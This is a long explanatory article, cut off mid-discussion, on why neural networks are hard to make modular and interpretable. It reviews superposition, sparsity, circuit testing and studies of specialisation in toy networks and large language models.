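# Training neural networks to be modular and interpretable: why it is hard, and what weight-sparse transformers have shown

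## What a modular network is, and why it would be easier to understand

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the layout of the steps, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers inside them. The finished network may translate or write software well, yet nobody, including its makers, can explain how it does so. Interpretability is the field that studies how trained networks work. Some of its researchers hope to build a modular network, whose computation is divided into parts that a person can examine separately. Several groups have tried, including Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models with nearly all connections removed and found that some behaviours were carried out by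 parts small enough to draw in full.

### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. A weight of zero is the same as having no connection. The result is the neuron's *activation*, which changes with the input even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

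Training works by gradient descent. The network processes some examples, and the training program scores the error as a single number, the loss. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats the process with new examples. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model's average error on the kind of text it trained on is its *pretraining loss*, which Gao and colleagues use as their measure of capability.

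The basic training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it doesn't specify how the network should compute them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and one position in that list is a *channel*. The model works through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule, leaving out some rescaling, as

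stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

At any depth, then, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written to it.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a set of neurons that processes each token's stream separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The better the query at one token matches the key at another, the more of the second token's value the head copies to the first. In "Ada lent Tom her bicycle because she", a head could carry information about Ada to "she".

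Ordinary neural networks are *dense*, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. In such a network, an MLP neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel, so a list of its connections explains very little.

### Features, circuits and how to test them

A natural first step in studying such a model is to find the inputs that activate a given neuron. A *monosemantic* neuron responds to one concept, but many neurons are *polysemantic* and respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed cause is *superposition*: the network represents more features (its internal counterparts of concepts) than it has dimensions, so features share neurons, which causes little interference if they rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

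A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. The parts are called nodes and the connections between them are called edges, but the size of a node varies between researchers. Some treat a whole attention head as one node. Gao and colleagues use the smallest units available, so each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a read from or write to one residual channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight that joins two nodes.

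Researchers test a circuit by removing parts of the network and observing how its behavior changes. *Zero ablation* fixes a part's activation at zero, while *mean ablation* fixes it at its average over ordinary text. If a neuron's activation is always close to 3, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network a value that never normally occurs, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than from lost information. Mean ablation avoids this problem by setting the activation to about 3. But if a neuron's activation is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, its mean is 5, which also never normally occurs.

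A circuit is *sufficient* if the behaviour remains when everything else is removed, and *necessary* if removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. Neither property implies the other. If a network holds two copies of the same mechanism, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. A component that every behaviour relies on is necessary for all of them but sufficient for none. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Researchers use these tests as evidence of *faithfulness*, the degree to which the circuit reflects what the full model computes. The tests can fail to establish faithfulness, and Gao and colleagues themselves call mean ablation an imperfect measure.

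### Two kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" can describe weights or activations. A *weight-sparse* model has most of its weights at exactly zero, and the number of nonzero weights is its L0. Gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so many methods instead penalise a smoother quantity, either the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (the L2 penalty). L2 shrinks large weights strongly but small ones hardly at all, so it tends to leave many small weights where L1 leaves zeros.

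*Activation sparsity* means that only a few neurons are active on any one input. Even a dense model, which has many nonzero weights, can have it. Neither weight sparsity nor activation sparsity guarantees readable neurons. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) agree that sparse weights make the relations between neurons much simpler to analyse, but they cite a study in which pruning networks (deleting some of their weights) did not make individual neurons clearer.

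### What "modular" can mean

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and arguments often slide from one to another.

A network has *structural modularity* if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity this way, by connectivity alone. A part of a network has *functional specialisation* if removing it harms one task or kind of input and has little effect on the others. *Selective use* means only that different parts run on different inputs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, point out that one existing definition of modularity, subnetworks that can operate independently, combines a claim about wiring with a claim about function.

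A network of four neurons is enough to show how these differ. Each neuron (A, B, C and D) outputs the sum it receives. The network takes two numbers, x and y, and must return x at one output and y at another.

In one version, A reads x + y and passes it to B, while C reads x − y and passes it to D. No connection joins A and B to C and D, so the wiring among the four is as modular as it can be. The outputs are (B + D)/2, which equals x, and (B − D)/2, which equals y. If C and D are set to zero, both outputs become (x + y)/2. Both are then wrong, because each output depends on both pairs.

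In the opposite case, the jobs are distinct but the wiring is not modular. Suppose A and B both read x, and C and D both read y. A and B also each connect to C with a weight of 5 and to D with a weight of −5, so C holds y + 10x and D holds y − 10x. The outputs are (A + B)/2, which is x, and (C + D)/2, which is y because the 10x terms cancel. All four connections among the neurons run between the pair that handles x and the pair that handles y, and any other way of pairing the neurons still leaves at least two connections running between pairs. The jobs are nonetheless distinct, because removing A and B destroys the x output and leaves the y output exact, while removing C and D does the reverse.

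A network that uses only some of its parts on each input needs a switch to choose them. Suppose A and C each carry x, B and D each carry y, and a coin toss sends each input either to A and B or to C and D. Only one pair runs at a time, but both pairs do the same work, and neither specializes in a particular kind of input.

These networks are contrived, but they all compute the same function without error, so a training procedure based only on the error cannot distinguish them.

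In larger networks too, one of these properties can occur without another. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, treat response to specific inputs as a separate property, and found in small trained networks that structural modularity does not guarantee functional specialisation. The main example of selective use is the mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called "experts". Such a model uses only a fraction of its weights on any token, but Gao and colleagues class it as dense because nearly all of its weights are nonzero.

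*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that experts in two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, have some thematic coherence but cover many unrelated topics, rather than a single subject such as medicine or mathematics. The study used a separate network to split the activations into fine-grained features, took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 would fall in one cluster. Random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. In the deepest layer tested of each model, the average was 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the clusters rely on automatically generated descriptions of the features, but both are far above one.

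Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert. Training also usually penalizes uneven use of the experts, which spreads tokens on the same topic across different experts.

### The case for modularity

A modular model is attractive because, as Räuker and colleagues put it, a person can understand the whole by analysing its parts separately. Herbert Simon made the underlying argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where he called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way.

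His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the temperatures within each room have nearly evened out, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track everything that happens next.

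Modularity reduces the number of interactions to study. A network of 100 neurons has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and in the worst case an analyst has to consider every one. If the neurons are split into ten groups of ten that barely interact, each group has 45 pairs, for a total of 450. Treating each group as a single unit adds 45 pairs of groups, which makes 495, a tenth of the original number. Counting pairs understates the reduction, because neurons also act in larger combinations. If each neuron is either on or off, 100 neurons have 2^100 possible patterns, about 10^30. Ten groups of ten, studied separately, have 1,024 patterns each, or 10,240 in total.

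All of this depends on the groups barely interacting, so the connections between them must be weak in total, not just individually. Each neuron has 9 partners inside its group and 90 outside. If every outside connection is a tenth as strong as an inside one and they all push the same way, their combined strength equals that of the inside connections, and the division into groups explains little.

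Simon ran into a related problem in economics. Household consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy, so he had to adjust his scheme to account for it. A transformer's residual stream is similar, because every layer reads from it and writes to it.

Sparse weights also reduce the number of interactions to describe, but they don't require the network to divide into groups. Simon generalised near-decomposability into the "empty world hypothesis", that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", so a tolerable description can leave out most possible interactions. OpenAI describes a bet of this kind, on networks with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections each. If 100 neurons are connected at random so that each has four partners, only 200 of the 4,950 possible connections remain. The network will not generally divide into groups that barely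 interact, but there are far fewer connections to trace.

Simon argued that evolution should favour modular structure, meaning wholes made of stable parts. He illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose unfinished work falls apart whenever the telephone rings. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. Tempus has no sub-assemblies and has to start over. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. It is not clear that the argument carries over to trained networks, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling a network part by part.

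Simon also left open how much of the order people find in the world is there because they fail to notice disorder. A researcher who searches a model for small, tidy circuits may likewise miss whatever is untidy. The evidence therefore has to show whether training can produce parts that barely interact, or that do distinct jobs, and whether those parts explain what the model does or only the portion that is easy to draw.

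## Theory: why ordinary training has little reason to separate functions

The four-neuron networks in the previous section all compute the same function, so a loss based only on outputs is the same for all of them. But the result of training also depends on penalties on the weights, the limited number of neurons, the random initial weights and the structure of the data, any of which could make separate parts more or less likely. Most of what theorists know about this question comes from networks small enough to solve exactly.

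### The same function at every angle

A network with two hidden neurons and no ReLU (the function that turns negative sums into zero) can copy two inputs, x and y, to two outputs. In the separated solution, one hidden neuron holds x and the other holds y. Four of the eight weights are 1 and the other four are 0.

Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, so that the hidden neurons hold mixtures:

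h₁ = (x + y)/√2 and h₂ = (y − x)/√2.

The output weights undo the rotation, because (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = x and (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = y. The outputs are the same as before for every input, but all eight weights are now 0.71 or −0.71.

| | Separated | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Output error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squares (L2 penalty) | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 4 | 5.66 |
| Nonzero weights (L0) | 4 | 8 |

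Rotation never changes the length of a vector, so the sum of squares stays at 4 and an L2 penalty is the same at every angle. L1 and L0 penalties are both lower at the separated solution. Rotating away from it by one degree doubles L0 to 8 but raises L1 only to 4.07. L1 therefore has a slope that gradient descent can follow back to the separated solution, while L0 has none. Experiments are needed to show whether L1 works better than L2 in practice.

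A ReLU breaks the symmetry between the separated and rotated networks. If x = 1 and y = 0, the rotated hidden neurons receive 0.71 and −0.71, the ReLU replaces the second value with zero, and both outputs are 0.5. The separated network still returns 1 and 0, so it now has a lower loss. But if x and y always lie between 0 and 1, a bias easily removes this advantage. Adding 0.71 to the second hidden neuron's sum keeps it from going negative, and the output layer can subtract the extra amount, so the rotated network again returns x and y exactly.

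In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a layer has a *privileged basis* if something such as a ReLU makes its individual neurons special. In a transformer, the MLP neurons have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. Leaving aside some rescaling, one could rotate the stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

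Rotating the hidden layer hides the separation between functions but doesn't destroy it, because anyone who knows the angle can reverse the rotation. Some researchers therefore look for modules among directions in a trained network instead of among its neurons.

### Sharing dimensions saves capacity

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is harder to undo. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so some of them overlap.

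Three features in two dimensions illustrate the trade-off. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. The overlap (inner product) between any two arrows is −1/2. If only the first feature is on, a readout along its arrow gives 1 and readouts along the other two give −1/2. A ReLU turns those negative values into zeros, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If two features are on, the readout for each gives 1/2 instead of 1. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, if all three are on equally, the arrows cancel. The result is the same as when every feature is off, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

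How much this matters depends on how often features are on together. Suppose each of the three features is independently on 1 per cent of the time. Two or more are then on together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third causes an error whenever the third is on, which is 100 times in 10,000. The average squared error is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.01 without, so sharing gives a much lower loss. Dropping one feature becomes better once each is on more than about 46 per cent of the time.

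Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained small models to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually on, the model represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity (each feature off 80 per cent of the time), it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

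*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more exact condition for a related model with quadratic neurons. As Shi and colleagues summarise, the most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, a fair coin toss has 1, and a feature that is on 1 per cent of the time has about 98.

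Features that rarely occur together tend to be unrelated. Packing features efficiently therefore favors putting unrelated ones, such as French grammar and chemical formulas, on the same neurons, which is the opposite of giving each subject its own module.

Superposition also obscures the connections between features. In the three-feature example, the network only has to copy each feature to itself, which takes three connections. But because all the arrows overlap, tracing the weights from feature to feature gives nine connections, six of them with strength −1/2. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these by-products interference weights. When they trained two models on the same task from different random starts, only the useful connections matched. In a more complex version, the useful connections and the interference weights overlapped in size,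 so an analyst could not remove the interference just by discarding small connections. These findings are presented as preliminary, but if they carry over to large models, two unrelated functions could still look connected.

### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far only store features and read them back. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, and sharing would matter less if it worked only for storage. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small trained network can compute absolute values in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a larger task, computing the AND of every pair of many on-off features, such as "the text is French and is a legal document".

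With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random handful of features and give it a bias of −1, so that it activates only if at least two of them are on. A neuron connected to "French", "legal" and "question" will also respond to French questions, so no single neuron identifies a pair. The average over all neurons connected to both "French" and "legal" does identify that pair, because few features are on at once and false activations usually add little to the average. The number of neurons needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features if the inputs are in superposition, and more slowly if each feature has its own input.

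These results describe growth rates, and the constants are large. For separate inputs, the bound contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network with random weights already makes all the pairs readable, so an analyst's ability to read a feature from a network is weak evidence that the network uses it.

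Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that even when features share neurons, a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features for a broad class of tasks, including lists of ANDs. They also built networks that come close to this limit. Ignoring constants, the limit for 1,000 neurons is about 100,000 features, compared with 1,000 if each feature has its own neuron. A layer can store far more features than it can compute, since the number it can store grows exponentially with its width.

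The limit applies to a fixed design, with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, whose weights must be able to specify any task in a large family. Under those assumptions, the limit is on parameters rather than neurons. Adler and Shavit conclude that sparsifying a model past some point makes it lose functions. But their argument does not rule out spreading the same number of nonzero weights over many more neurons, so that each neuron does less.

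It is less clear that gradient descent finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. The first network seemed to do better than one neuron per feature would allow, but Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the gain to an unintended mixing of features in the target outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and found that, with squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Language models are trained on a different loss from either of these. The case that training favours sharing is stronger for storing features than for computing them.

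### Sharing by accident

Features can share a neuron for reasons other than a shortage of neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features and found that some neurons still represented two features.

Their explanation starts with the random initial weights, which give each feature slightly more weight on some neurons than on others. Training increases each weight that helps represent the feature, in proportion to its current size. An L1 penalty on the activations reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow, small ones shrink to zero, and the neuron that started with the most weight usually ends up representing the whole feature.

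Sometimes one neuron starts training with the largest weight for two features. With m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of this. Half the time, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training removes the weaker one from the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, a ReLU at the output removes the interference, and both features stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so training should leave about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons if the network has 256 neurons and 4 if it has 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula well. To bring the expected number below one, the network would need more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 for every feature.

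Two features never occur together in this model's training data, so opposite-sign sharing doesn't raise the loss. If they often occurred together, each co-occurrence would raise the loss, and training might undo the sharing. The result is most plausible for features that almost never occur together, which could be true of most pairs in a large body of text.

Initialization can also make neurons more readable. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that starting the biases at a negative average value gave about as many single-feature neurons as the best L1 penalty on activations, at a comparable task loss. Two networks can therefore do a task about equally well but differ in how readable their neurons are because of their initialization.

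### When training does learn separate parts

These arguments leave open whether a network trained on a task with clearly separate parts would learn to separate them. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied this in linear networks, where they could calculate the whole course of training.

The simplest example has eight objects, one for each combination of size, shape and colour. The input gives an object's three properties and a flag unique to that object. Some outputs depend only on the properties, and others are unique to the object. A network that computed the first group of outputs from the properties alone would generalise well. Three randomly chosen objects are enough to learn that mapping in 57 per cent of cases, and four in 91 per cent, whereas learning the full mapping requires all eight.

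Jarvis and colleagues proved that a dense network never learns this separate mapping on any dataset in the family they defined. To see why, suppose one output must equal the colour, coded as 1 or −1. The network can take part of the answer from the colour input, with weight a, and the rest from the eight flags, with weights of 1 − a or −(1 − a). Any value of a gives the right answer for all eight objects. The sum of squared weights, a² + 8(1 − a)², is smallest at a = 8/9, where a ninth of the answer comes from the flags. In a linear network, gradient descent from near-zero weights reaches this solution even without a penalty. The sum of absolute weights, a + 8(1 − a), is smallest at a = 1, so an L1 penalty on this mapping would remove the flags' contribution altogether.

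Dividing the network into modules helped only if the division was exactly right. When Jarvis and colleagues gave the two groups of outputs separate hidden layers but connected both layers to all the inputs, the flags still influenced the wrong outputs. This stopped only when they separated the inputs as well, and it returned when they grouped even some flags with the properties. An engineer would therefore need to know the structure of the task in advance to choose the right modules.

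They also tested a nonlinear image network on rows of three handwritten digits. One set of outputs identified each digit, and another treated the whole number, from 0 to 999, as a single category. In an ordinary network, the error on individual digits could not reach its minimum until the error on whole numbers had fallen, and the digit outputs generalised less well to new images. In a network divided into two streams, the digit outputs reached nearly zero error on both the training images and new ones.

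In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which separation is the best solution. They call a code modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable. Their networks copy variables through a hidden layer whose activations can't be negative, with a penalty on the squares of the activations and weights to represent energy use.

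The rotation example shows how the cost works. Let x and y each range from −1 to 1, and give each hidden neuron the smallest bias that keeps it from going negative. The rotated and separated networks have equal squared weights, so only the activation energy differs. The answer depends on which combinations of x and y occur:

| Pairs (x, y) in the data, equally often | Energy if separated | Energy if rotated by 45° |
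|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first dataset, x and y can be at their lowest together, so a neuron that adds them needs a large bias, and separating them is more efficient. In the second, they never reach their lowest values together, so a small bias is enough and mixing them is more efficient. The two variables are uncorrelated in both datasets, but only the first includes the corners of the range, where both variables are extreme.

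Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact version of this condition for linear networks. Separation is always best if the data include every extreme combination, even if the variables are correlated. In borderline cases, removing a single data point can switch the best solution from separate to mixed. They found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. One network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. The hidden layer kept the two answers separate when the data included every combination. It mixed them when the researchers removed the corners of the data, but not when they removed the diagonal.

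The energy penalty was essential, because without the constraints the hidden layer did not separate the answers even when they were independent. Standard training has constraints similar to some of these, such as ReLUs and weight decay (a form of L2 penalty), but it does not usually penalize activity. The theory also assumes that the network copies its inputs perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this assumption, very rare combinations no longer affected the result.

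### Does structure in the world produce modules?

There is also an argument that ordinary training might separate functions. Simon's empty world hypothesis holds that most things interact weakly with most other things. If so, the problems a network learns to solve also fall into loosely connected parts, and a network that predicts the world well might have to reflect that structure. Living things seem to support this, since evolution is also a blind search and it produced separate organs such as hearts and stomachs.

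One version of the argument is that a modular organism adapts faster when the environment changes only one part of a task, because it needs to change only one of its own parts. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that simulated evolution produced modular networks when goals varied in this way, though at least one later attempt to reproduce the result failed. In any case, ordinary training lacks this variation because its objective stays fixed.

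Another version of the argument is that ordinary training gives a network little reason to limit its connections. In a body, a link between distant cells takes up material, space and energy, so it has to be useful enough to justify them. In a dense layer, every neuron can take input from every neuron in the layer before it with no added penalty in the loss. If connections were scarce, a network would have to keep the most useful ones, and those would tend to follow the structure of the task.

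The results of Jarvis and colleagues count against the simplest form of the argument. Their data contained the structure, and a solution that kept the parts separate would have generalised better, yet the dense network mixed them. Dorrell and colleagues found that structure in the data did lead to separate codes, but only with a penalty that discouraged mixing. Structure in the data may provide a way for a network to divide, but something in training still has to discourage mixing.

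### From small networks to large ones

None of this establishes how mixed a large language model is. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In their models, the researchers choose the features and how often each occurs, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. The case for superposition also depends heavily on features being sparse, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of a language model's features are.

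Real models provide some indirect evidence. One toy model of superposition predicts that loss falls in proportion to one over the network's width, an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues discuss, measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models. This is close to the prediction, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

The theory also deals mostly with single neurons and features, but modules can be much larger. A group of 10,000 neurons could hold thousands of features in superposition and still interact little with the rest of the network. Its neurons couldn't be interpreted individually, but the group would be a structural module and perhaps a functional one too. The proofs about sharing neither predict such groups nor rule them out, so researchers have had to look for them in trained networks.

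## Measurements: how modular ordinary trained networks are

Several groups have studied networks trained only to do a task, with no attempt to keep functions apart. Their findings differ, largely because some examine connection strengths, some single neurons, and others directions that span many neurons. The earliest of these studies, from 2021 and 2022, mostly used small networks.

### Cutting up the weight graph

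One approach ignores the data and looks only at the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph, in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a line whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They then looked for a division into 12 groups that cuts as little strength as possible. The measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

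n-cut = sum over groups of (strength leaving the group ÷ total strength attached to its neurons).

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. In the four-neuron network where A connects only to B and C only to D, no connections leave either pair, so the n-cut is 0. If all connections were equally strong and the neurons were split at random into 12 equal groups, the average share would be about 11/12, or 92 per cent.

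Finding the best division would take too long, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering. This method computes eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph and uses them to give each neuron 12 coordinates. Strongly connected neurons tend to have similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm then groups nearby neurons.

A network can have a low n-cut just because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled copy. The table gives their results for networks with four hidden layers that recognise handwritten digits, converted from n-cuts to shares. Pruning deleted 90 per cent of the weights late in training. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them.

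| Training | Share leaving a group | Same, after shuffling | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 83% | 86% | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 76% | 54% | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 80% | 78% | 1 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, pruned | 69% | 72% | 3 of 5 |

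Plain training therefore produced only slightly more structure than chance. When 84 per cent of a group's connection strength leads outside it, nobody can study the group on its own. Pruning and dropout together widened the gap over chance to about 7 percentage points.

The L1 networks were much harder to divide than their shuffled copies. This is surprising, because the rotation example in the previous section gave reason to expect more separation from L1 than from L2. One possible reason is that shuffling a network with only a few large weights leaves disconnected fragments, which are easy to separate, whereas a working network has to keep its inputs connected to its outputs.

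Small convolutional networks, a common design for images, were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Six larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but often by small margins. For one of them, ResNet-50, the n-cut was 4.13, against 4.19 after shuffling.

The structure seems to come from learning something, not from gradient descent as such. Networks that failed to memorise random labels for random images were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When Filan and colleagues cut the number of images to 3,000, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. The task also mattered. Some networks had to add two digits shown side by side, which allows each half of the image to be processed separately.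 After pruning, these networks were 6 points below their shuffled copies, compared with 1 point for networks that saw the same digit twice. The difference was much smaller with pictures of clothing.

Filan and colleagues also tried to increase clustering. One method added a penalty on eigenvalues of the graph's matrix, similar to later losses that reward clustering directly. In small pruned networks, it lowered the n-cut from 7.1 to 5.5, while test accuracy fell from 93 to 90 per cent. Another method took less compute and changed only the initial weights. It assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups at random, multiplied the weights between groups by 0.6 and those within groups by 4.6, and then trained the network as usual. In the pruned digit networks, the share of strength leaving a group fell from 74 to 48 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, but the method had little effect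 in convolutional networks. Because the groups were random, the lower n-cut does not show that the groups came to do different jobs.

### What the groups do

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) objected in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that clusters of neurons may not correspond to functions. A neuron can simply pass signals along, so two functions may share it while relying on different weights. They therefore looked for the weights behind each function. After training a network, they froze its weights and, for each function, trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights. This leaves a small set of weights that is sufficient for the function. Deleting that set from the full network then tests whether it is necessary.

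"Are Neural Nets Modular?" tested whether trained networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when they need one function twice. Broadly, the networks separated different functions but did not reuse weights for a repeated one. In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks identifying the weights needed for each operation overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the layers between.

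Another network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights for the first sum, accuracy on it fell from 100 to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94 per cent. The network had learned addition twice, although a single adder could have handled both pairs. An analyst who worked out how the first adder works would still have to study the second.

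Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the adder in the same format and send the answers to different places. Ordinary weights move and transform information in the same step. In a related experiment, a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Later tasks shared few weights with earlier ones until the free weights ran out. This fits the theoretical argument that networks share parts when they are short of capacity.

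Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the neurons in 249 small digit-recognition networks by behaviour. Two neurons can be similar because the same changes in the input affect them, or because they affect the output in the same way. Different formulas for input similarity gave broadly matching groups, and so did different formulas for output similarity, but the input groups had little in common with the output groups. Neurons that detect related things don't necessarily contribute to the same answers, so which neurons belong together depends on the kind of similarity measured.

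Dropout raised their modularity score far more than L1 or L2 did, although they had predicted that it would lower the score by spreading functions out. It made neurons into near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. The same effect may explain the dropout results of Filan and colleagues, in which case the tighter clusters partly reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

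### Single neurons in large language models

More recent studies remove neurons from language models and measure which tasks the models get worse at. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, tested on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each test item is a pair of nearly identical inputs with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two inputs by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. They then kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task.

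Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0 per cent. Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by replacing their activations with those from the other input in the pair. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 per cent on tasks in different domains. Language neurons were the most selective (20.4 per cent within the domain against less than 0.5 outside it), while social-reasoning neurons had a weaker effect (7.9 against 2.0). GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

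This is good evidence of functional specialisation in ordinary models, but not of four self-contained blocks. Even two tasks in the same domain had mostly different top neurons. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.1 per cent of their neurons or less, so the 3.0 per cent overlap between domains is also far above chance. The pattern held for cutoffs from 0.05 to 5 per cent, but even the highest cutoff leaves most of each network out of the comparison.

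In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) came to a more mixed conclusion with three smaller models. They measured how each neuron's average activity was divided among four academic subject areas, such as biomedicine and the humanities. A neuron with no preference would have 25 per cent of its activity in each. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60 per cent in any one subject, yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85 per cent of the time.

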